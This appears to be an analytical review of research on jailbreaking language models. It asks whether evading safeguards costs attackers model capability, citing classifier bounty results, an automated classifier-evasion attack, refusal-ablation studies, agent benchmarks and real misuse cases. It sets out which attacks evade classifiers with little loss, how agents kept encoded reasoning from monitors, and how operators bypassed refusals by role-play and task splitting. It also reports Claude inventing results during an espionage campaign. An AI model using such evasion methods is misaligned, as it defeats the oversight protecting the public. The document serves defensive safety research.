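After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no more than informational interest, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures:

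| Measure | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

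Poor answers lower the capability gain. If a jailbreak produces many results and only an expert can tell which ones work, the attacker still needs that expertise. The scale therefore covers the jailbreak tax as well as the attacker's alternatives.

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0, however easy or public the jailbreak is.

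Adding the scores can be justified as a way to estimate expected harm, which is harm multiplied by likelihood. The first two measures describe conditional harm, and the other two describe how quickly and how often attackers could use the jailbreak. On a scale where each step multiplies severity, adding scores has the same effect as multiplying the quantities behind them. No sum on such a scale can represent zero gain, which is a good reason for a separate stopping rule. Anthropic does not give this justification, and it holds only if assessors' scores are well calibrated.

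The company illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used Java software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been high. If the technique worked only on that flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, but assessors could still have raised the final level, because a new critical flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons for raising it.

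If a jailbreak gets a present-day model to find the same flaw, the attacker gains no capability, because scanners already detect Log4Shell. The jailbreak therefore rates CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the rating differs because the attacker's alternatives have changed.

A scanner recognises Log4Shell because someone has described it, but a model that finds it by reasoning about the code might also find flaws that nobody has described. An assessor who tested a jailbreak only on known flaws would miss this ability and give the jailbreak a score of zero, since scanners can already find those flaws. A fair score requires testing the jailbroken model on new targets and comparing its findings with those of other models.

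Anthropic sets the limits of Fable 5's safeguards in a similar way. It aims to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. It considers help with vulnerabilities those models can easily find low-risk, since defenders need that help too. The company will therefore try to block less as its competitors' models improve.

### Attackers can go to the weakest capable model

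FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which gives results from July for four leading models, argues that if attackers can choose among models, the security of the best-defended one may matter less than that of the worst. An attacker refused by one model will probably try others until one complies, unless the attacker gives up or someone notices first.

FAR.AI estimated that $58 was enough to find a jailbreak of xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for cybersecurity alone. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its method would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, at least 240 times the cost for Grok.

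If these costs are right, an attacker with $1,000 cannot afford to break Fable 5, so making it ten times harder to break would not affect them. Raising the cost of breaking Grok and Gemini above $1,000 would affect them. FAR.AI thinks this is achievable because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already have defences against.

The costs are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and an expert would find more jailbreaks. The argument also works only if the model that is easiest to jailbreak is capable enough for the attacker's purpose, which the leaderboard does not test. If that model makes fatal errors in a laboratory protocol, the attacker would still need to jailbreak a more expensive model that does not.

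Real misuse is loosely consistent with the argument. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models rather than Fable 5. But attackers could not have used Fable 5 for most of that period, so the cases are weak evidence of which model they would have preferred.

### When nothing else comes close

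The reply to the weakest-model argument is that sometimes one model is far ahead of the others. Attackers who need its extra ability can't get it elsewhere, so a jailbreak gives them the whole difference in ability between that model and the next best.

Anthropic believes it has such a model in Mythos 5, which it describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's tests of skills such as exploit development, Mythos 5 did far better than Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when Fable 5's classifiers flag a hacking request. A jailbreak that fooled those classifiers throughout an attack could therefore give the attacker Mythos 5's full advantage over Opus 4.8. Anthropic also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups work on chemical or biological weapons. Such groups already have experts, so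 an ordinary model would add little for them.

Both arguments can be right about the same model. Fable 5 may not help an attacker looking for simple flaws, which Kimi or Haiku can also find, but may greatly help one looking for flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Because the gain depends on the task, a single estimate of a jailbroken model's danger will be too high for some tasks and too low for others.

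Models that achieve the same result can also differ in how much they help an attacker. Anthropic judges uplift in real cases by speed, scale and depth, and argues that the greater danger from AI comes from attackers doing every stage of an attack faster, on more targets and with fewer resources. If a weaker model finds a flaw after a hundred attempts and the leading model finds it after one, comparing only whether they can find it would show no gain, even though the difference would matter to an attacker searching thousands of programs.

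Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite judgement about biological weapons. Anthropic's August report cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times. This does not worry Mowshowitz much, because AI will speed up almost all mental work. Mowshowitz worries more about a model that lets people do what they could not otherwise do at all. The two judgements probably differ because hacking can be repeated on many targets, so speed increases the damage, while a single success with a biological weapon could be catastrophic.

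A model's lead over others is temporary. Once a poorly guarded model matches the leading one, attackers gain less from jailbreaking the leading one, as happened with Log4Shell once scanners could detect it. Strong safeguards on a leading model therefore give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the means to find them.

### Which alternative should count

The fourth view has a serious weakness, which is that every developer can use it at once. Suppose four companies each release an equally capable model with no effective safeguards. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because attackers would use the other three. Yet together the four companies have given attackers access to everything the models can do.

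For this reason, Anthropic's *Risk Report* gives two assessments. *Marginal risk* is what the company's models add to the risk from other developers' models. *Absolute risk* is what the risk across the industry would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the example above, each company's marginal risk is zero, but the absolute risk is as high as it can be.

The 2025 safeguards report uses the tools available in 2023 as a fixed baseline, so a competitor's carelessness cannot make Anthropic's own models look safer. The severity scale instead compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time.

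Each baseline suits a different decision. For a company that has just learned of a jailbreak, current tools are the right comparison, because the company needs to know what the jailbreak newly allows attackers to do. A government setting rules for the whole industry should use a fixed baseline or the absolute risk, because its rules determine what the alternatives will be. A company deciding whether to release a model is between these two cases, because it can't control its competitors but its own release becomes part of the baseline for everyone else.

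### Whether a safety case can count on worse answers

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a model is safe enough to deploy. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for the most capable models not rely on jailbreaks making the models meaningfully less capable. They would let a developer discount uplift only after testing the specific combination of model, jailbreak and task.

Suppose a developer expects a universal jailbreak to be available one day in five, and assumes that using it removes half of the attacker's gain. Attackers then get 20% × 50% = 10% of what they would get from a model with no safeguards. If using the jailbreak in fact removes only 3% of the gain, they get 20% × 97% = 19.4%, nearly twice as much. The developer would have to roughly halve the time for which jailbreaks are available to get back to 10%.

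The uplift trial might seem to count against the recommendation. It tested people on a dangerous task, and the jailbreak appeared to remove most of the model's advantage. Zhu and colleagues mostly used harmless exam questions, but in their preliminary test on a long task carried out by an AI agent, the average performance loss was 40%. A developer could reasonably conclude that jailbreaks still weaken models on the tasks that matter most.

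But the trial shows the effect of one jailbreak, and a safety case has to cover jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that most known jailbreaks seemed to make its models worse. The UK AI Security Institute developed an automated attack that same month, according to the think tank CNAS (2026), and Zhu and colleagues later measured a loss of about 2% under that attack. Anthropic's statement may have remained true of most jailbreaks, but it no longer described the one a well-resourced attacker would choose.

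Developers can also build this assumption into a safety case without noticing. When Anthropic tested its classifiers in 2025, it discarded disguises that were too complex for a helpful-only model to answer, then reported that the classifiers blocked 99.7% of the rest. This is reasonable for the model used in the test, because a disguise the model cannot read does not help an attacker. But a later model may be able to read the discarded disguises, and the developer would then have no evidence that the classifiers block them. The developer would therefore have to rebuild the test for each new model.

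The recommendation therefore holds for deciding whether to release a model, since a developer makes that decision before knowing what attackers will find. It is too strict for responding to a reported jailbreak, because the developer can then measure how much the jailbreak degrades the model and first fix the jailbreaks that degrade it least, as Anthropic's response plan and the severity scale both provide.

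Repeating the uplift trial with a current model would give a safety case better evidence. The new trial would need more than eight people in each group and the jailbreak that least reduces the model's abilities, rather than whichever one testers had just found. A fourth group could use a jailbroken version of the best poorly guarded rival. Comparing the two jailbroken models would show how much an attacker gains by breaking the better-defended one, and comparing the rival with the internet would show how much help is already available elsewhere.

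## Does getting past a stronger safeguard cost the attacker more capability?

A developer may hope that a stronger safeguard will reduce both the chance of a successful jailbreak and the harm a successful one does. An attacker would have to disguise or distort a request more to get past the safeguard, which should weaken the model's answer.

This hope is justified only if stronger safeguards force attackers to use more elaborate attacks, and more elaborate attacks reduce the model's capability more. The second condition is largely true of the attacks researchers have measured, but the first has at least one important exception, an automated attack that gets past some of the strongest classifiers in use and barely affects the model's answers.

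### Longer attacks cost more

In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce the model's ability more. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 would mean that ranking the jailbreaks by added text gave the same order as ranking them by lost ability.

The correlation held both among encodings alone (0.59) and among the other jailbreaks (0.72), so it wasn't only a result of encodings tending to be both long and damaging. The correlation was strongest on GPQA Diamond (0.85) and weakest on CloningScenarios (0.41), where the prompts were already so long that extra text made less difference.

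How strange the text looks matters less than how long it is, probably because some of the longest encodings replace each letter with a string of repetitive symbols. Each symbol is easy to predict, but the model has to work through thousands of them to recover the question.

A longer attack isn't necessarily stronger, though. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers, so the correlation shows that elaborate attacks reduce the model's capability more, but not that attackers need them.

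### What attackers got in the classifier tests

The tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are more direct evidence, because people were trying to beat a strong safeguard and the researchers graded the answers they obtained. Sharma and colleagues had language models turn a helpful-only model's answers into a rubric for each question, then give each submitted answer a point for every expected detail it contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only model's average.

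Of the 113 reports attackers submitted, nine had passing answers to more than six of the ten questions, and none had passing answers to all ten. When the researchers instead required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report passed on more than five. Many attackers had therefore got past the classifiers but received less detailed answers.

The thin answers are weak evidence that the model lost ability. Sharma and colleagues paid for an answer once it had half the detail of the helpful-only model's, so attackers had little reason to improve it further. The grading could also overrate answers. Some attackers gained points with very long answers full of loosely related material, and others reworded the question until it sounded harmless. The researchers think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than the helpful-only model's.

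Another experiment better supports the developer's hope. The researchers sent a random tenth of the attackers' prompts to versions of the model with different safeguards.

| Safeguards on the model | Prompts that got a passing answer |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only) | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

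Even with no safeguards, the model gave a passing answer to only about one prompt in six. Sharma and colleagues think this is because attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. That would fit the hope that getting past a stronger safeguard leaves attackers with less capability, since the changes would have spoiled the answer on any model. But the sample includes every failed experiment, so it is better evidence about typical attempts than about the few that worked.

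Cunningham and colleagues kept the half-detail threshold in their 2026 tests, and counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got passing answers to more than five of their eight questions. For the later systems, they also gave attackers practice questions with the rubrics, and increased the reward by 5% for each extra answer that reached three quarters of the unguarded model's detail. This gave attackers a reason to keep their answers detailed, so an answer with little detail is better evidence that getting past the safeguard reduced the capability they could get from the model.

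One of these later systems used a classifier that took little compute to screen every exchange, and a better one to check whatever the first flagged. Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, but none produced answers as detailed as the unguarded model's to all eight questions. However, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks of this system using automated tools and substantial effort.

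Rubric scores still don't measure whether the details are correct. On GPQA Diamond, which has known answers, Claude Opus 4 had lost 56% of its score under one attack of the kind that beat the older classifiers and 34% under another. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls this variation "concerning" because it suggests that attackers could find other attacks that preserve more of the model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute soon published such an attack.

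### An attack that costs almost nothing

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated search for text that makes a classifier treat a harmful question as harmless. Zhu and colleagues compared this attack with the other jailbreaks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic guards with its classifiers. They applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts and recorded how often the deployed classifier failed to block the exchange. They then compared this evasion rate with how much each jailbreak reduced the model's performance on harmless exam questions.

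The last column below is a separate calculation that multiplies the evasion rate by the share of ability that remains. It estimates how much of the model's normal performance an attacker could expect per attempt, assuming the model loses the same share of its ability on harmful questions as on harmless ones.

| Jailbreak | Evasion rate | Ability lost | Expected performance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
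| Automated attack | 92–100% | Under 5% | At least 87% |
| Best attack using planted instructions | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% | 72–76% |
| Complex encodings | 52–92% | About a third | 35–61% |
| Most of the others | Near zero | Varies widely | Near zero |

The complex encodings fit the developer's hope, since they often get past the classifier but reduce the model's ability by a third. The automated attack contradicts it, because it evades the classifier at least as often as any encoding with almost no loss of ability. Many of the remaining jailbreaks damage the model's ability, and the classifier blocks them anyway.

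Zhu and colleagues also looked for a trade-off within the automated attack, using 135 variants from one run of the search. Some variants fooled the classifier much better than others, so if evasion reduces the model's ability, the variants that evade best should reduce it most. On GPQA Diamond with Sonnet 4.5, the correlation between a variant's classifier score and the capability loss it caused was −0.07. A lower score means better evasion, so the negative sign is consistent with a trade-off, but the correlation explains only about 0.5% of the variation and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

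The result is least certain for the strongest variants. Only six of the 135 had a classifier score below 0.7, while 83 scored above 0.9. When the researchers repeatedly drew six variants from each group of scores, the correlation averaged −0.01 but ranged from −0.42 to 0.37. A steep trade-off is unlikely, but the researchers could have missed a modest one.

### Why fooling a classifier need not harm the model

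A classifier like the ones in the 2025 tests is separate from the main model, which answers the question. An attacker can hide a question from the classifier, for instance by encoding it, but then the main model has to work out what the question is. The attacker can also leave the question readable and add something that causes the classifier to make a mistake. The main model won't necessarily make the same mistake, because it was trained differently.

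Zhu and colleagues suggest that the automated attack reduces the main model's ability so little because it changes the classifier's judgement without changing the question, so the main model can ignore the added text and answer normally. They did not test this explanation directly, but it accounts for the difference between the attack and the encodings. It also implies that a classifier could get better at catching encodings without increasing the minimum loss of ability from a successful attack.

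Getting past the stronger safeguard did take the institute months of research and, against Anthropic's classifiers, about 660,000 queries. In its parallel test on OpenAI's classifier, the institute's accounts were exempt from bans, and it says repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. It therefore recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. Such monitoring would make the attack harder to develop, but it would not make the answers worse if the attack succeeded.

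Anthropic's newest classifiers rely partly on the main model's internal states. Cunningham and colleagues added a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates from those states whether an exchange is harmful. To fool the probe, an attacker has to change the same states that the model uses to produce its answer. Anthropic argues that this is much harder than manipulating the model's output. It could also reduce the model's ability more.

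The extra loss of capability might still be small, because the probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal states. An attack may only need to shift that sum and could leave most other information intact. Zhu and colleagues' evasion rates don't separate the probe's contribution from the external classifier's, so they can't show whether fooling the probe reduces capability more.

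### Does refusal training behave differently?

Refusal training builds the safeguard into the model that answers. If refusing and reasoning rely on the same internal processes, an attack that disrupts refusal could also damage reasoning. Researchers have tested this on open-weight models by removing the internal signal for refusal and measuring what else changes.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), removing the signal from six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters changed their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, by at most 2.1 points. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that removing refusal from four reasoning models lowered most of their scores on harder reasoning tests, typically by 5–30%. This suggests that refusal and ability are partly entangled. The tests may explain much of the difference between the two results, because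 the first study allowed only a few tokens per answer, which left no room for reasoning.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares older and newer releases of open-weight models. Removing refusal had become harder in some families but not in others. Most models lost little ability when refusal was removed, but a few lost a lot. The largest average losses over five tests were 21 points for Gemma 4 31B, the newer model in its pair, and 8 points for OLMo 2 32B, the older in its pair. Newer safety training therefore does not consistently increase the ability a model loses when its refusal is removed.

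Editing a model requires access to its parameters, but an attacker can sometimes get past refusals with a prompt alone and little loss of capability. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes a jailbreak with which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on 20 harmless chemistry tasks than it did with a nearly identical prompt. That prompt had the same detailed worked example but left out the jailbreak's cover story. The test therefore shows that the cover story did no measurable harm, though 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small loss.

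Nikolić and colleagues compared many attacks on the same refusals and found that an attack's success rate did not predict its jailbreak tax. For example, fine-tuning and one of the rewriting attacks got a Llama model to answer biosecurity questions about equally often, but the rewriting attack reduced accuracy far more. Success rate and jailbreak tax were weakly correlated when the model had been fine-tuned to refuse, and slightly correlated on the largest Llama model's biosecurity answers. An attacker who wants a more reliable jailbreak therefore does not have to accept much worse answers.

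Their scoring could hide part of a trade-off because it counted an answer as a success only if it was in the required format. If an attack confused the model so badly that it rambled, the rambling lowered the attack's success rate instead of increasing the measured loss of capability. Souly and colleagues did find a trade-off, but they may have exaggerated it by counting such rambling as willingness to answer, so neither result is decisive.

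Comparing refusals with classifiers also gives evidence against a simple rule that getting past a stronger safeguard reduces capability more. The institute says refusals are much easier to get past than classifiers. Yet the largest loss in Nikolić and colleagues' study, 92%, came from an attack on refusals alone, while Anthropic's classifiers were beaten by an attack in which its strongest model lost only about 2%. The studies used different models and questions, so they don't show that weaker safeguards cause larger losses, but they do show that the difficulty of getting past a safeguard is a poor predictor of how much capability the model loses.

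### How much depends on one attack

The evasion rates were measured on only 25 prompts, so each prompt is worth four percentage points, and a measured rate of 92% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 75% to 98%. This makes the ranking of the best attacks uncertain. But the small number of prompts is not the main weakness in these results, because it can't explain the gap between the automated attack and the many jailbreaks with evasion rates near zero.

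A bigger problem is that an exchange can evade the classifier without helping the attacker. If the model refuses or misreads the question, there may be nothing harmful to block. This could inflate the evasion rate of complex encodings, which models often fail to decode. It matters less for the automated attack, because the institute graded the answers to harmful questions. With Anthropic's classifiers in place, the answers contained on average 25.5% of the technical details in the institute's rubric, and 68% after some basic improvements to the prompts. Calculating a jailbreak tax from these scores would require an unrestricted model's score on the same questions.

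The 2% loss may also reflect only part of the attack. The institute used the automated text only against the classifier and got past the model's refusals with a separate, human-written jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues used harmless exam questions, which would not normally trigger refusals, and mention only the automated text in their description of the attack. If the human-written jailbreak reduced the model's ability by 10%, the combined loss would be about 12% (1 − 0.98 × 0.90), still much less than the loss from the complex encodings.

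Without the automated attack, the evidence would look quite favourable to developers. The next best attack reduces the model's ability by 10–14% and the complex encodings reduce it by about a third, while the jailbreaks that reduce it only slightly mostly fail. The negative result therefore depends on one attack, tested on one company's models.

One attack is enough to refute the claim that getting past a strong classifier must make the model less capable, but it doesn't show how often attackers can avoid that loss. The institute reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. Less skilled attackers may still have to use jailbreaks that weaken the model, at least until someone publishes one that doesn't.

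### A test that could settle it

Researchers would need to vary the strength of the safeguards on a single model. They could prepare one version with only refusal training, one that adds an external classifier, and one that adds both a classifier and a probe. They would then randomly assign teams of attackers to the versions and give each team the same time and budget. They should pay attackers according to the quality of the answers they extract, so that attackers have a reason to get as much detail as they can.

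Each successful jailbreak, including the part that gets past refusals, would then go through a test with known answers. The most important result would be the lowest tax at each level of protection, since a skilled attacker will choose the jailbreak that does least damage:

- If the developer's hope is right, the lowest tax will rise with each stronger safeguard.
- If fooling a separate classifier is harmless to the model, adding an external classifier will increase the attackers' hours and queries but not the lowest tax.
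- If safeguards inside the model are different, the lowest tax will rise when the researchers add the probe.

The teams should also use several unrelated automated methods, so that the outcome does not again depend on a single attack.

An easier first step would be to test existing jailbreaks. Researchers could make a classifier stricter in stages, by lowering the score at which it blocks an exchange, and record the smallest capability loss among the jailbreaks that still work at each stage. This would miss new attacks developed against the stricter settings, so it could overstate how much capability attackers lose to strong safeguards.

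FAR.AI's leaderboard already has much of what a comparison across companies would need. In its July 2026 results, FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two models with the weakest safeguards, and adding questions with known answers would show how much capability a model loses under each one. But FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two models with the strongest safeguards, so measuring the loss there would take attackers as capable as the institute's.

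## Which tasks lose most under a jailbreak: recall, reasoning and agent work

Most of the losses measured so far are on exam questions that a model answers in one go. A dangerous project takes much longer, because someone has to find information, make a plan, carry it out and fix what goes wrong. Attackers can now hand long stretches of this work to an *agent*, a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line and takes many steps without a person prompting each one. If jailbreaks damage long tasks more than single answers, exam results make a jailbroken model look more useful to an attacker than it is.

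The small errors that a jailbreak causes build up over a long task unless someone repairs them. Let *e* be the share of steps that the jailbreak spoils, *c* the share of those mistakes that someone catches and repairs, and *n* the number of steps that all have to go right:

loss on the whole task = 1 − (1 − *e* × (1 − *c*))ⁿ

If a jailbreak spoils 1% of the steps in a task of 100 steps, and nobody repairs them, the chance of finishing falls by 63%. If the model or the attacker repairs 80% of the mistakes, it falls by only 18%. The harm therefore depends on how often the model makes mistakes and how easily an attacker can spot them.

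### Recall and reasoning

Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each of their five tests requires by testing models without a jailbreak. They compared the models' scores when asked for an immediate answer with their scores under the best of the study's prompts, most of which let the models reason first. They call the difference the "reasoning gap". On WMDP Bio, the models averaged 85.8% when they answered immediately and 86.9% with the best prompt, so the questions mostly test recall. On GPQA Diamond, the average rose from 53.7% to 78.5%.

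The table compares the gap with the average loss under the 28 jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues report the losses for WMDP Bio and GPQA Diamond, and the other three were calculated in the same way from their scores.

| Test | Reasoning gap (percentage points) | Mean loss under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio | 1.1 | 12.0% |
| ProtocolQA | 6.8 | 11.6% |
| VCT Text | 7.5 | 19.3% |
| CloningScenarios | 17.2 | 24.6% |
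| GPQA Diamond | 24.7 | 21.8% |

Jailbroken models tend to lose more performance on tests that need more reasoning. This link is clearer in the more capable models. The rank correlation between the gain from reasoning and the loss under a jailbreak was 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, 0.60 for Sonnet 4 and 0.30 for Haiku 4.5. Haiku lost 33% on WMDP Bio even though reasoning added nothing to its score there, probably because it often failed to decode the question.

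Five tests are very few for this kind of comparison. A correlation of 0.90 means that the two rankings match except that two neighbouring tests are swapped. Five of the 120 possible rankings match at least that well, so chance alone would produce such a result about 4% of the time. The three models took the same tests under the same jailbreaks, so their results are not independent confirmations. The tests differ in subject, length and answer format as well as in reasoning. Zhu and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive.

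The results for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking cast doubt on whether the need for reasoning is the main cause of the losses. Reasoning added 33.3 points to the model's score on both GPQA Diamond and CloningScenarios, yet under the jailbreak the model lost 5.5% on the first and 25% on the second. If the length of the disguised CloningScenarios questions explains the difference, a strong model can reason well under a jailbreak as long as it doesn't first have to decode a very long text. That would still be a problem for someone running an agent on disguised text, because agents read and write a lot.

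### Harder problems did not lose more

Nikolić and colleagues found no similar effect in mathematics. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on school arithmetic and three levels of competition problems. Without a jailbreak, it solved 93.9% of the arithmetic problems and 90.1%, 77.1% and 44.5% of the competition problems, from easiest to hardest. The losses under jailbreaks did not grow with difficulty, as they should have if jailbreaks mainly disrupted long reasoning. The two attacks that repeatedly rewrite the prompt caused their largest losses on the school arithmetic.

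Even school arithmetic takes several steps of reasoning, so the two results contradict each other less than they seem to. The experiment compared easy reasoning with hard reasoning, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared tests that need almost no reasoning with tests that need a lot. Most of the performance loss from a jailbreak may appear as soon as a task requires any reasoning, and extra difficulty may add little.

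Rewriting may also have damaged easy and hard problems alike. Scoring only the problems the model answered could have hidden an effect too. If a jailbroken model tended to leave the hardest problems unanswered, the ones it answered would have been easier than average.

The result counts against the rule that harder tasks always lose more. But a competition problem is a single question with all the necessary information in the prompt, so it is a poor substitute for a task that takes hours and involves outside tools.

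### When the model has to carry out a whole task

Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of an agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks from an internal Anthropic evaluation. The agent searches the web, uses other tools, delegates work to other copies of the model and writes a final answer. The model was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, so refusal training could not explain a lower score.

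Without a jailbreak, the agent scored 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks, five of them encodings, cut that score by an average of 40%, to about 35%. Zhu and colleagues report that the same model lost 8–15% on single questions.

The loss varied widely around the average. One simple encoding reduced the agent's performance by only 1.7%, while another reduced it by 60.7%, and a prompt that placed the request after a long series of examples reduced it by 75.6%. Every jailbreak except the first encoding reduced performance by at least 10%. An attacker could therefore keep nearly all of the agent's ability by using the first encoding, if the safeguards did not recognise it.

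At first the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which a monitoring system would have detected. To make the test realistic, the researchers told the agent to keep its reasoning, its instructions to other copies of itself and its final answer encoded. Only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns stayed encoded, depending on the encoding, so a real monitor would probably have stopped many of these runs. An agent that kept everything encoded might have done worse, because models are worse at reasoning in encoded text than at translating it.

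The other weakness is that the researchers tried only one way of adapting single-question attacks to agents. The automated attack that barely affected exam scores did much more damage on agent tasks. Zhu and colleagues think this is because its added text interfered with the agent's instructions, which an attacker could probably fix by rerunning the search for agents. The 40% could therefore be too high for a skilled attacker, although the incomplete disguise might make it too low.

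With only thirty tasks, chance could also shift the scores a lot. If each task were scored pass or fail, the margin of error on the baseline alone would be about 18 points either way. An average drop of 40% across nine attacks is large enough to suggest a real loss, but the figures for individual attacks are rough.

### An older test that found almost no loss

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It used 110 harmful tasks in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment, along with harmless versions on the same topics. The agent had to use two to eight tools per task, usually in the right order, and a checklist gave partial credit for each correct step.

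A single jailbreak template, with small changes for agents, cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate from 85.2% to 16.7%. The jailbroken model scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse, compared with 82% on the harmless versions. GPT-4o scored 84.2% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 89.9% on the harmless versions, a loss of about 6%.

The template left the task in plain language, so the agent didn't have to decode anything or keep up a disguise, which probably explains much of the difference from the later test. The tasks were also far easier, needing three or four tools on average. A jailbreak that spoiled 1% of steps would reduce the chance of completing four steps by only about 4%. The tools were simulated, and most were designed to let an agent notice a mistake and try again. Andriushchenko and colleagues say the tasks test basic skills, not abilities that are dangerous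 in themselves.

The study also found a loss that does not show up on exams with harmless questions. GPT-4o sometimes started a harmful task but completed it harmlessly, for example by writing a post that discouraged self-harm instead of encouraging it. An agent whose refusals are only partly suppressed may sabotage a task midway, and the attacker might not notice until later.

Jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.1% on average in a set-up with more random variation, and 79.7% when the researchers kept the best of five attempts at each task. Some of this gain came from avoiding refusals, and a real attacker would have to recognise which attempt was best.

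More recent work on agents has mostly tested whether safeguards hold. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) catalogued 116 jailbreaks and found that tests of attacks on agents' tools still cover few kinds of agents and tools. In their experiments on two small open-weight models, filtering could make the final response safe while the planning, memory or tool use remained unsafe. Judging an agent by its final response can therefore miss harm, such as a fraudulent email it sent before refusing to continue.

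### What attackers have achieved in practice

Developers' misuse reports show agents doing long tasks for real attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations. The operators got past Claude's refusals by pretending to work for security firms that were testing defences, and they split the work into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

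Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting stolen data. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The group broke into a few of its targets.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It reported login details that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check everything. Nobody ran the same operation with an unrestricted model, so we can't know whether the deception caused these errors. Splitting up the work may have deprived the model of useful context, but models also make things up in legitimate work.

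Later cases suggest that such errors have not prevented large operations. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, the same way of working has spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. One criminal group took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A single hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

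Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse. The cases do show that some attackers completed long tasks despite safeguards and model errors.

Mistakes may matter unusually little in hacking, because an attacker finds out within seconds whether a stolen password works. Mistakes are therefore easy to catch, which corresponds to a high *c* in the formula above. In weapons development, an error may not show up until a physical test. The September report describes a group in Yemen that used several copies of Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions.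 Its test launch apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. The failure could have had many causes, so it isn't evidence that the evasion made the software worse, but it shows that feedback can come late and require an expensive test.

In a case involving bird flu, an attacker got less help because safeguards kept the stronger models out of reach, not because a jailbreak had damaged those models. A researcher planning experiments to adapt the virus to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers kept the work on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the company judges that these weaker models gave limited help, mainly clerical.

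Even if a jailbreak made a model worse at long tasks, some attackers could still do harm by connecting the steps themselves. Anthropic found that several of the most serious break-ins in its September report came from operations in which a human directed every step. Such an attacker needs only good single answers, which the strongest models still give under many jailbreaks. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they coordinate the work, rather than by technical skill. Worse performance on long tasks would most hinder people who rely on the model for that coordination.

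### What a better agent test would need

The test by Zhu and colleagues would be stronger with a working monitor that ends a run as soon as it detects something harmful. An agent that slips into plain text would then fail the task, as it might in reality, instead of getting credit for work that a safeguard would have stopped. The researchers should also report the score without the monitor, to show whether agents fail because they have lost ability or because they don't disguise their work well enough.

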